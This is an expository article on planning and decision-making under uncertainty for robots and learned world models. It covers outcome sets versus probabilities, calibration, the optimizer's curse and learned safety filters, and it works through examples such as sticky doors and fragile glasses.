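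Most planners apply one fairness assumption to every action. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) uses this standard assumption, but it examines whether an agent can avoid certain fail states forever. The reason for listing an outcome doesn't affect the answer. The paper describes how to check this kind of safety with a strong-cyclic planner. The method adds an imaginary goal to the possible outcomes of every action in a safe state and turns each fail state into a trap with no way out. A plan is then strong-cyclic exactly when it can never enter a trap. The imaginary outcome never occurs, so the fairness assumption is false, but this doesn't matter because the agent doesn't need to reach the imaginary goal.

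### Turning ignorance into outcomes

A learned model can list several outcomes for an action that really has only one. Aineto and Scala build such models on purpose. Their learner keeps a *version space*, the set of all models consistent with every demonstration so far.

Suppose a robot presses a wall switch in a room where the lamp is off and the blind is down. Afterwards the lamp is on and the blind is still down. The switch clearly turns on the lamp, but it might also lower the blind, which nobody would notice if the blind was already down. It might also work only when the blind is down. Aineto and Scala's "complete" model merges all these candidate explanations. It allows an action wherever at least one candidate allows it, and lists every result that at least one candidate predicts. For a room with the blind up, it therefore lists two outcomes. The lamp comes on in both, but the blind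 stays up in one and goes down in the other.

These lists shrink as data arrive. If the robot presses the switch with the blind up and the blind stays up, the learner discards every candidate in which the switch lowers the blind, and only one outcome remains. With enough demonstrations, the merged model converges to the true one.

Until then, a planner that assumes fairness can choose a plan that never reaches the goal. If the goal is to lower the blind, "press until the blind is down" is strong-cyclic in the merged model, but if the switch only controls the lamp, a robot that follows this plan without learning will press forever. A robot that keeps learning would drop the false outcome after one press and make a new plan. Strong plans from the merged model can also fail, because the model may allow actions in states where the robot can't perform them.

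A sticky door breaks Aineto and Scala's assumption that every action has a single result, and the learner can detect this. If the robot pushes the door twice from the same state and it opens only once, no candidate model fits both demonstrations, so the version space becomes empty. Aineto and Scala treat an empty version space as a sign that the demonstrations contain noise or that the true model was never among the candidates. An empty version space doesn't prove that the door is sticky, because the state may omit a relevant fact, such as whether somebody turned a lock between the two pushes.

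Their pessimistic "sound" model deals with the same ignorance by not letting the robot press the switch when the blind is up. Stern and Juba had already developed this approach in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) for agents whose actions must not fail, such as tiny medical robots inside a patient. Their learner studies a record of successful runs and, like the sound model, keeps every precondition that no run has ruled out. It counts as effects only the changes that appear in the record. For the switch, the preconditions include "blind down", so the robot presses it only when the blind is already down, and it doesn't matter whether the switch also lowers the blind. Stern and Juba prove that plans from the learned model always work by applying this argument to every fact in the state.

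The drawback is that the planner may find no plan when one exists. In their example, a truck carries a package between three places. In the first recorded run, it drives from A to B to collect the package, so the learner allows that trip only when the package is at B. The learner drops this condition after a run in which the truck makes the same trip with the package elsewhere.

Stern and Juba also prove how many runs are enough. With A actions, X state variables and at most d values per variable, the planner fails to find a plan for at most a fraction ε of new problems, with confidence 1 − δ, after

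(2 ln d) · (A/ε) · (X + log₂(2A/δ))

runs, provided that the new problems come from the same source as the recorded ones. The truck example has 12 actions and two variables, one with three values and one with four. For an ε of 10% and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 3,600 runs. The plans that the planner does find are safe however few runs it has seen.

This guarantee also requires every action to have a single result. If the learner were trained only on successful runs of a robot handling glasses, its data would include no slips or breakages, and the learned model would list *held* as the only outcome of a grasp.

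The optimistic and pessimistic models complement each other. Aineto and Scala tested both on four standard planning problems and scored how well each model distinguished transitions that work from attempts that fail. The merged model generally did better with few demonstrations, and the pessimistic one overtook it as demonstrations were added. The pessimistic model also did better where actions had strict preconditions, as in stacking blocks.

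### What one probability hides

A probability for a single attempt combines chance and ignorance into one number, but a planner needs to separate them to consider a second attempt. The table gives the probability that a door is still closed after a given number of pushes. The middle column is for a sticky door whose unknown failure rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

| Pushes | Sticky door, fails half the time | Sticky door, unknown failure rate | Door that may be locked |
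|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.5 |

In the middle column, a door with failure rate q stays closed for n pushes with probability qⁿ. The average of qⁿ over all values of q from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), so ten failures in a row have a probability of 1/11, about 93 times the probability for a door known to fail half the time. After ten failures, the chance that the next push also fails is 11/12, because the failures are evidence that the door is very sticky.

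"Push until open" still succeeds with probability one on the door with the unknown failure rate, because the probability that the first n pushes all fail, 1/(n + 1), shrinks towards zero. But the average number of pushes, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. A planner that only checked for a strong-cyclic plan would accept both this door and the one that takes two pushes on average.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same point with coins. Two agents both assign tails a probability of 1/3. One believes the tosses are independent, and the other believes the coin lands the same way every time. The first agent assigns five tails in a row a probability of 1/243, or about 0.4%, while the second still assigns it 1/3. A test that scores predictions of single tosses can't distinguish the two agents.

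It isn't always necessary to distinguish ignorance from chance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant if the agent only has to make a decision. The source is irrelevant for a robot that is allowed to push the door only once.

Treating ignorance as chance can make a stated risk too high as well as too low. Suppose the glasses a robot handles all come from one batch. There is a 50% chance that the batch is unbreakable, and otherwise each grasp breaks a glass with probability 0.002. The risk for a single grasp is 0.001, as in the earlier example. If the grasps were independent, the chance of at least one breakage in 1,000 grasps would be 63%, but because the glasses share a batch, it is 43%. A shared unknown rate makes long runs of successes or failures more likely. This lowers the risk for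 a robot that must never fail, but raises it for one that needs at least one of several attempts to succeed.

For events that happen only once, nobody may ever be able to tell chance from ignorance. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) considers predictions such as whether a particular patient will survive for five years. Observed outcomes can't show whether the patient had a 70% chance of surviving or the result was determined from the start. A robot that can push the same door again can gather more evidence. Ten failures in a row are 1,024 times as likely if the door is locked as they are if it sticks half the time, and a single success after a failure shows that the door wasn't locked, unless somebody unlocked it in between.

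### Two roads and one snowstorm

An unknown fact can also link the results of different actions. In Goldman and Boddy's example, the skier can drive to either of two resorts, and there is a 10% chance of a blizzard. Each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise. A given road is therefore clear with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.9091, and blocked with probability of about 0.091.

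The same storm affects both roads, so the probability that both are blocked is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.001², or about 0.081. A planner that assumes the roads are independent will calculate 0.0909², or about 0.008, which is about a tenth of the correct figure. If the skier wants a plan that fails at most 5% of the time, this planner will accept the two roads with a stated success rate of 99.2%, when the true rate is 91.9%.

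The second road hardly helps, because the skier needs it only when the first is blocked. In that case, the probability of a blizzard is 99%, and the probability that the second road is also blocked is 89%. Goldman and Boddy calculate that planning for the second road improves the chance of success by less than 1%, and suggest that a very determined skier consider Switzerland instead. Adding more local roads would increase the error from assuming that each is blocked independently. With ten roads, that assumption puts the chance that all are blocked at about four in 100 billion, although the chance of a blizzard blocking all ten is 3.5%.

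The simplest correction is to add the blizzard to the state and give each action different probabilities with and without it. Goldman and Boddy warn that this becomes unwieldy if there are many such links and doesn't work if the agent can't observe the shared cause. Their more elaborate planner therefore builds a *belief network*, a graph of which facts influence which others, alongside the plan and uses it to calculate the probability of each branch.

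A worst-case planner doesn't need information about the storm. It lists *clear* and *blocked* for each road, so it already allows for both being blocked and requires a third option, such as Switzerland. It would still require one if the roads were independent and both were blocked on only one trip in 121.

### Can a learned model separate the two?

Machine learning researchers usually separate chance from ignorance by training an *ensemble*, a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points. They measure total uncertainty as the *entropy* of the ensemble's average prediction. Entropy is one bit for a 50% chance of *open* and zero for a certain result. The average entropy of the individual models' predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to chance. Subtracting this from the total gives a measure of how much the models disagree, which estimates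 epistemic uncertainty, the part due to ignorance.

This works well for an ideal ensemble. If every model gives the sticky door a 50% chance of opening, the whole bit of uncertainty counts as chance. If half the models are certain that the ordinary door will open and half are certain that it won't, each model's entropy is zero, so the whole bit counts as ignorance. Some designers of learned simulators use disagreement between models to detect when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation.

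Real ensembles don't cleanly separate ignorance from chance. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that estimates of chance were about as good as estimates of ignorance at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and that the two were also about equally good at predicting where human labellers would disagree. It concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty can't be split exactly.

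In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on a mixture in which 20% of the images showed house numbers instead. The networks should have disagreed most about the house numbers, but their disagreement was not systematically higher for these images. On average, it rose along with the estimate of chance. Discarding the images with the most disagreement also improved accuracy less than discarding those with the highest estimate of chance.

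Aldomà and colleagues give two reasons why disagreement fails as a measure of ignorance. All the models may be confidently wrong in the same way, and an ensemble's size limits how much disagreement it can express, to about 2.3 bits for five models. Confident shared error seems the more serious problem for safety, because it gives no warning and a larger ensemble may not fix it. They want models to estimate a third quantity, how plausible the input is. They acknowledge that this is very hard for images, and that earlier models sometimes rated unfamiliar images as more plausible than familiar ones.

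Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that the problem starts with the definitions. Suppose a robot has only ever pushed a sticky front door and must predict whether a back door will open. The back door either always opens or never does. The standard measure classes the robot's uncertainty as pure ignorance, since anyone who knew which was true would have none. But the standard definition of ignorance is uncertainty that more training data removes. No number of further pushes on the front door would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the back door, though a single push on the back door would eliminate it.

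Young therefore divides ignorance into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. If the robot occasionally pushes the back door during its normal work, the gap closes slowly. For example, if one push in 10,000 is on the back door, the robot needs on the order of 10,000 pushes to learn much about it.

Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can depend on the training method and be unrelated to the true level of ignorance. Some training methods push every model towards the correct average prediction. For the back door, every model would give *open* a 50% chance, and their agreement would make a locked door look like a sticky one. In an experiment, disagreement fell about a thousandfold while true ignorance stayed constant. With other training methods, disagreement only reflects the networks' random starting values, and the designer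 can raise or lower it by changing a setting.

Sale and colleagues, quoted in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), defend the distinction between ignorance and chance and attribute the alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that two terms are too few for all the quantities that researchers want to discuss. Alamri and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by deriving the various uncertainty measures from the choice of model and the rule for scoring its predictions.

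Some experimental evidence also supports estimating ignorance and chance separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate parts of a network for the two estimates. One part learns from prediction errors that better knowledge could reduce, and the other from ambiguity that persists in the labels. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without making the predictions worse. The method needs evidence of ambiguity, such as labels from several people for the same item. For a robot, the equivalent would be several pushes on the same door.

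Researchers have lacked a way to check estimates of how much uncertainty comes from ignorance and how much from chance, because the correct split is normally unknown. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) released 13 partly synthetic datasets for which they can calculate it. The correct split still depends on how it is defined, and they note that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

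A planner often doesn't need to separate ignorance from chance if its model correctly predicts the results of several attempts together. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) scores learned models on their predictions for ten inputs together as well as for single inputs. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a door stays closed after one push, and the same 50% after ten. Those probabilities are right for a door that has a 50% chance of being locked, and a planner using them won't keep pushing. But the robot that has only pushed the front door can't learn these probabilities for the back door from its data, so someone who knows about locks would have to supply them.

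## Why can a calibrated model still state a false probability of failure?

Designers usually judge a model's probabilities by their calibration, or how well they match actual frequencies. Mathematicians have proved that acting on calibrated forecasts is safe in one precise sense, but calibration alone doesn't establish a claim such as "this plan breaks a glass less than once in a thousand runs." Such a claim is about one particular plan, often over many steps and in conditions that the agent helps to bring about.

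### What calibration secures

Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to a breakage in situation x. Let y be 1 if a grasp there would break the glass, and 0 if it wouldn't. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define perfect calibration as

E[y | f(x) = v] = v, for every probability v that the model gives.

The agent chooses an action a and receives a payoff u(a, y). If it takes a forecast v at face value, it picks the action σ(v) that maximises

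v·u(a, 1) + (1 − v)·u(a, 0).

With a calibrated model, no other rule that uses only the forecast earns more on average. For every rule g that turns forecasts into actions,

E[u(σ(f(x)), y)] ≥ E[u(g(f(x)), y)].

The proof sorts situations by their forecast:

1. Take all the situations with the same forecast v. A rule that sees only the forecast must choose the same action in all of them.
2. Because the model is calibrated, y is 1 in a fraction v of these situations. Action a therefore earns v·u(a, 1) + (1 − v)·u(a, 0) on average.
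3. σ(v) is the action that makes this as large as possible. Since it does at least as well as any other rule for every v, it also does at least as well overall.

Suppose that a successful grasp scores 1, a breakage scores −500, and leaving the glass alone scores 0. If we ignore slips and let v be the probability of breakage, the expected score of grasping is (1 − v) − 500v, so grasping is better than leaving the glass alone when v is below about 0.002. A robot with a calibrated model can apply this threshold to the model's forecasts as if they were the true probabilities.

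*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and pairs it with "no surprises", which means that the average loss the agent expects equals the average loss it suffers. Step 2 of the proof also establishes "no surprises". That guarantee falls short of what a safety claim needs because it holds only on average, over the whole mix of situations for which the model is calibrated. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out that the result suits agents who care only about their average payoff. Someone who wants a minimum payoff with high probability needs a different guarantee.

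### Rare failures hardly move the score

Suppose the model assigns *broken* a probability of 0.00001 on every grasp, when the true probability is 0.001. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Here it is 0.00099, which most people would consider excellent. Yet the model implies a 1% risk of breaking something in 1,000 independent grasps, when the true risk is 63%.

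The harm this does depends on the stakes. Gopalan and Hu show that if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent that trusts miscalibrated forecasts loses at most twice the expected calibration error, or about 0.002 here. The limit grows in proportion to the range of payoffs. If a success has a payoff of 1 and a breakage has a payoff of −10,000, the limit is about 20 per grasp. The robot's model then predicts an average gain of 0.9 per grasp, so the robot goes ahead and loses an average of 9.

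Scores that compare forecasts with outcomes can also fail to reveal the error. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the true probability is 0.001, stating 0.00001 worsens the expected score by only about 0.1%. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes that the score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A forecast of 0.00199 would therefore have the same expected score as 0.00001, although it would put the risk of a failure over 1,000 grasps at 86% instead of 1%.

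*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) gives an example where the score seems to rank two forecasts wrongly. If an event has a probability of 1/1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 1/400. A safety engineer would much rather have the second forecast, because over 1,000 grasps it implies a 92% risk of failure, while the first implies no risk. Jewson recommends scoring forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. On this score, as with relative entropy, a forecast of zero for an event that can happen counts as an infinite error, and a forecast of 0.00001 when the true probability is 0.001 worsens the expected score by 46%.

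The logarithmic score is better for this purpose, but it can't reveal the error until a glass breaks. A test of 1,000 grasps has a 37% chance of including no breakage, and in that case the forecast of 0.00001 beats the correct one on both scores.

A similar problem arises with outcomes that vary in size, such as rainfall. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that no *proper* scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about the most extreme outcomes. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't do better on average than by stating the true distribution. Allen and colleagues therefore define *tail calibration*, which uses a ratio instead of a difference. They divide the actual probability of exceeding a threshold by the average stated probability. As the threshold rises, this ratio should approach 1, and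 the amounts by which outcomes exceed the threshold should also follow the stated distribution. For the glass, the corresponding ratio is 0.001/0.00001, or 100, so the error is obvious. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) makes tail calibration part of model training.

Tail calibration closes this gap if the record contains enough failures to estimate the ratio. An outcome set doesn't need those failures. As long as *broken* is in the set, a worst-case planner refuses to grasp the glass whether the stated probability of breaking it is 0.001 or 0.00001. A set that omits improbable outcomes doesn't give this protection, because an outcome outside the set can dominate the expected loss, as *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) shows.

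### An average can hide the dangerous days

Now suppose the glasses are slippery in wet weather, so that 1% of grasps break a glass on wet days and none do on dry days. If one day in ten is wet, the overall rate is 0.001, and a model that gives 0.001 every day is perfectly calibrated. For a robot that works only on wet days, that figure is ten times too low. Over 100 grasps, the model's figure implies a 9.5% risk of a breakage, but the true risk is 63%.

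The theorem about acting on forecasts still holds, but it compares only rules that use the forecast alone. With a penalty of 500 per breakage, the best such rule is to grasp every day, which averages about 0.5 per grasp. A robot that also checked the weather would stop on wet days, when grasping loses about 4 per attempt, and would average 0.9.

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy has the same value under a calibrated model as in reality, where value is an average over the states that the policy visits in the long run. The wet-weather example shows why that isn't enough for a safety claim. The model is right that a robot working every day breaks one glass per 1,000 grasps on average. But it gives a 9.5% chance of a breakage in a day of 100 grasps, when the true chance is 63% on wet days and zero on dry ones, or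 6.3% overall. The model's figure is too high on average because breakages cluster on wet days, as they did with the glasses from one batch.

Malik and colleagues warn that calibration isn't enough, because a model that gives every transition the same average probability can be calibrated but useless. They also want forecasts to be *sharp*, meaning as close to 0 or 1 as possible.

Measuring calibration is also awkward when a model lumps different situations together. In an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu, one door always opens and another never does. A model that gives each a 50% chance of opening is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. If the model instead gives 50.1% to the first and 49.9% to the second, it is slightly closer to the truth, but its error rises to 0.499 because the two doors now have separate forecasts. The common fix is to put similar forecasts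 into bins, but the result can then depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that nobody can estimate this error with guaranteed accuracy without further assumptions. They propose a substitute that compares situations with neighbouring forecasts.

The standard reply to the problem of averages is *multicalibration*, which requires the model to be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups as well as overall. Gopalan and Hu show the need for it with a model of disease risk that is right for the general population but wrong for a small number of patients with a particular medical history. If "wet days" is one of the groups, a multicalibrated model has to give 0.01 on average on those days, so a model that gives 0.001 every day is not multicalibrated.

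This closes the gap for groups that somebody thought to include and that have enough data. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakage on a wet day, the robot needs about 300 wet-day grasps, which means about 3,000 grasps in all. If the danger arises only on wet days with a new brand of glass, and one glass in a hundred is that brand, the robot needs about 300,000 grasps in all.

An outcome set avoids the false probability because it includes *broken* however rarely it rains. But a planner that uses one set for all weather also will not grasp on the nine days in ten when nothing can go wrong. If the state includes the weather, the set for dry days can omit *broken*, provided someone is sure that glasses never break on dry days.

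### Planners select for error

A planner picks the plan with the lowest estimated failure rate. Suppose it has 100 candidate plans, each of which fails 1% of the time, and a designer tests each one 300 times. The chance that a plan passes all its tests is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so about five of the 100 have a clean record. The planner picks one of those five and reports a failure rate of zero. Over the next 100 uses, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

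The tests were sound, and the 100 estimates average about 1%, as they should. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the problem and showed that someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The lowest of the 100 estimates is never above the estimate for the truly best plan, so on average it is no higher than that plan's true failure rate, and usually lower. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

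The more options a planner compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it chooses. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve, the option that looks best out of three is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. This rises to about 2.0 for 30 options and 2.5 for 100. A planner that searches a world model may compare millions of plans. Even if the model is calibrated across all the shelves in a kitchen, its stated probability of failure may be too low for a few of them, and a planner looking for the safest shelf will tend to choose one of those.

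Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an unusually good estimate as partly luck and use Bayesian statistics to move it towards the typical value. In the example, the plans average three failures each, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, which is the spread that chance would produce if all the plans were equally good. A Bayesian analysis of the whole batch would therefore estimate a probability of failure near 1% for every plan, including the five with no failures. The adjusted estimates are calibrated even for the plan that the planner picks, but they depend on the assumption that the plans resemble one another.

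The designer can also run the chosen plan another 300 times, which has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. These have to be trials of the plan itself, because training a second model on fresh data and using it to judge the plan may not help at all, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*.

Their simplest example can be recast as a gripper. The result improves as the gripper squeezes harder, up to 99% of its full strength, then drops steeply to zero at full strength. An engineer collects unlimited data on random strengths and fits a straight line through the origin. The line is very accurate on average because it is badly wrong only in the top 1% of the range. But the planner picks full strength, where the line predicts 99.5% of the best possible result and the true result is zero. A second model trained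 on new data would have the same slope and the same error. Squeezing one glass at full strength would reveal the problem.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a system that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard evaluation method still showed employment gains of about 60%, within the 22–75% range that earlier studies had reported for real refugees. They also surveyed 55 papers on data-driven decisions from one leading journal. Of these, 53 evaluated their policies with a model in this way, and seven of those 53 cited calibration as a reason to trust the result.

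A reported gain can still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the groups behind the refugee studies produced new estimates that don't rely on a model and, according to Bastani and colleagues, rigorously established gains. Such estimates use only past cases where the decision matched what the new policy would have chosen, and weight them by how likely that decision was. They require past decisions to have been partly random, with known probabilities, and they are imprecise when there are many options, since few past cases match. Very few of the matching cases would include a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts.

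Another response is *decision calibration*, from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). It requires correct forecasts of the losses in a given set of decision problems, so that the loss the agent calculates in advance equals its actual average loss. In the version used by *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), the tester groups cases by the action the forecast leads to, and the average forecast in each group must match the average outcome. The paper proves that acting as if such forecasts were true gives the best worst-case result of any rule based on them.

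Comparing the model's predictions with actual results helps with both rare failures and selection. When a breakage costs 10,000, the gap between an expected gain of 0.9 per grasp and an actual loss of 9 is hard to overlook. If a tester looks only at the plans that the planner chooses, the mismatch between a stated failure rate of zero and an actual rate of 1% is visible too. Both checks need data on the actions that the agent takes, so the tester still has to run new trials.

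Whether an outcome set avoids the optimizer's curse depends on where the set came from. If an engineer has listed failure as a possible outcome of all 100 plans, a worst-case planner rejects all of them, whatever the test results. If the planner builds its outcome sets from the tests, however, it does no better than a planner that uses probabilities. It rejects the 95 or so plans with at least one recorded failure and certifies that the other five never fail. It therefore selects plans whose possible failures are missing from its sets, and saying that these plans never fail is a stronger false claim than giving them too low a probability of failure.

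### The agent's choices change what happens

An agent's own policy can make the conditions of use differ from those of the test. Suppose that the robot from the wet-weather example starts to plan its own week, doing outdoor jobs on dry days and handling the glasses only when it rains. The breakage rate then rises from 0.001 to 0.01, although neither the glasses nor the weather has changed. The forecast of 0.001, which was calibrated on the old schedule, is now ten times too low.

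Multicalibration would have prevented this error, because a forecast that is calibrated on wet days stays calibrated when there are more of them. It doesn't help when the policy changes outcomes within a group. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model trained on past patients and treats only those with a good predicted chance of surviving six months.

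Suppose, for illustration, that every past patient received radiotherapy, and that 60% of those with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and only 20% of patients with them survive without it. The model still predicts a 40% chance for these patients, so it is no longer calibrated. Yet it has become better at separating patients who will survive from those who won't, because the difference in survival rates between the two tumour types has grown from 20 points to 40. A hospital that monitored only this ability would conclude that the model was working well.

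Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for simple policies of this kind. A model calibrated on past data stays calibrated in use only if, for each type of patient, the treatment either stays the same or makes no difference. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. Losing calibration can therefore be a sign that a model was useful. If a robot responds to a 1% forecast of breakage by drying the glass first, and the glass then never breaks, the forecast was too high because the robot acted on it.

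Unlike the hospital's model, a world model takes the action as an input, so it can forecast the same patient's outcome with and without radiotherapy. But those forecasts are reliable only if the state includes whatever guided past choices. Suppose human operators used a fast grip only on glasses that looked sturdy, and one in 1,000 broke. If the robot's sensors can't tell sturdy glasses from thin ones, its model will give every glass a 0.001 risk of breaking under the fast grip. The true risk may be far higher when the robot uses that grip on thin glasses.

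Recalibrating the model during use eventually corrects its probabilities, but the robot has to break glasses in the process. In the procedure of Malik and colleagues, the agent acts, adds the results to its data, and retrains its model on part of the data. It uses the rest to fit a correction that maps the model's stated probabilities to observed frequencies, then repeats the cycle. After the change of schedule, 300 grasps would break about three glasses, where the old forecast implied 0.3. Breaking a few glasses to correct a forecast is reasonable, but this method is unsuitable for a failure that must never happen.

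Some forecasting methods keep calibration error low even if an opponent chooses the outcomes after studying all the earlier forecasts. Foster and Vohra published the first in 1998. Gopalan and Hu report that its total error over T forecasts grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3). Ignoring constant factors, the guaranteed average error after a million forecasts is about 0.01, ten times the probability of *broken*. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take a trillion forecasts. Later methods improve only slightly on this, and no method can make the total error grow more slowly than T^0.54 in the worst case. A robot in an ordinary kitchen would probably do much better than these limits, but it couldn't base a guarantee on that.

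An outcome set doesn't change when a familiar situation becomes more common. If *broken* is on the list for wet days, it stays there whether the robot works on one wet day a year or 300. But the set can still miss outcomes when the new policy leads to situations that never arose before. A robot that has only carried one glass at a time may start stacking ten on a tray to save time, and neither the outcome set nor the probabilities it learned from single glasses will cover dropping all ten at once.

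## What happened when learned world models were used to judge safety?

Malik and colleagues tested how their recalibration procedure affected performance but did not measure safety. Their main result comes from HalfCheetah, a standard benchmark in which a program learns to make a simulated two-legged figure run. With a recalibrated world model, the planner came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. The score rewards speed and has no penalty for accidents, so the gain is little evidence that recalibration makes the planner safer.

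Their second planning task used sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Each day the planner ordered perishable goods, and every unit that spoiled or was out of stock counted equally against it. Recalibrating the model cut the total from 20,506 units to 16,793. Stockouts fell from 5.4% of units shipped to 2.8%, but waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2%. Recalibration would therefore have pushed a store with a firm 2% limit on waste over that limit.

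Malik and colleagues argue briefly, but did not test, that if an agent's 90% range for its next state lies in a safe area but the model is miscalibrated, the agent has a higher chance of entering a failure state. They corrected each dimension of the state separately, and warn that recalibration becomes intractable when a state has many interdependent dimensions. World models that work from camera images have states like this, and researchers who use them to judge safety have taken a different approach.

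### How a safety filter works inside a learned simulator

A *safety filter* is a program that checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces the dangerous ones. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, describe the usual design for robots with cameras. It has four learned parts:

- The *encoder* compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z.
- The *dynamics model* predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
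- The *classifier* l(z) gives a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures. It learns from recorded runs with failure labels.
- The *safety value* V(z) measures how close the robot will come to failure, starting from z, if it does its best to stay safe.

Leaving aside a discount factor that helps with training, the safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions a of V(z′) },

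where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. Suppose l is the distance to the nearest obstacle. If a car is 5 metres from an obstacle and even its sharpest turn will take it within 1 metre, then l is 5 and V is 1. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does.

The program learns V by trial and error inside the dynamics model, without moving the real robot. It also learns a backup policy, which always picks the action with the highest V. When the robot is working, the filter predicts the state that the robot's next planned action will lead to. If V in that state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

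Engineers can prove that a filter of this kind keeps a system safe if they have the correct equations of motion and description of failure. The calculation resembles the backward search for strong plans, but it assigns a number to each state instead of building a set of solved states. The proof doesn't carry over to the learned version, because the dynamics model, the classifier and V may all be wrong. The learned version also isn't a true worst-case calculation, because its formula picks the best action without considering the worst outcome that action could have. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, acknowledge that when chance affects the outcome, the method deals only with the expected safety violation.

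Seo and colleagues also show how a learned simulator can miss a danger. A simulated car had to avoid two zones, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a path into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. In effect, the model's set of possible outcomes did not include the failure, so a filter trained on such predictions will rate the path as safe.

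### Two ways to allow for a wrong simulator

Seo and colleagues deal with this by treating unfamiliar situations as failures. They train an ensemble of models to predict the next latent state and use the disagreement among their predictions to measure unfamiliarity. When the program learns V, it counts any predicted step with disagreement above a threshold as a failure, so the backup policy steers away from unfamiliar states as well as known dangers. This resembles counting *noise* as failure in the block-stacking rules described earlier.

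The method sets the threshold from recorded runs kept out of training. For a new run of the same kind, it guarantees with a chosen probability that no more than a chosen fraction of steps exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't limit missed dangers, because nobody has a representative sample of dangers that the data don't contain.

In a test where the car had never entered the forbidden area during 1,000 training runs, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states.

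In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with an ordinary learned filter and 20% with the new one, which left 8% of the tasks unfinished. A variant that measured total uncertainty, without separating ignorance from chance, failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% unfinished. With either of the two better filters, the arm still failed in about one attempt in five, which is far from the kind of guarantee a designer would want for a glass.

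They also tried the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with a world model trained on 720 runs, 90 of which were failures. They replayed 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, and it collapsed in fewer of them under the new filter than under the ordinary one. Their formal assurance covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps, not the whole filter, and they point out that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

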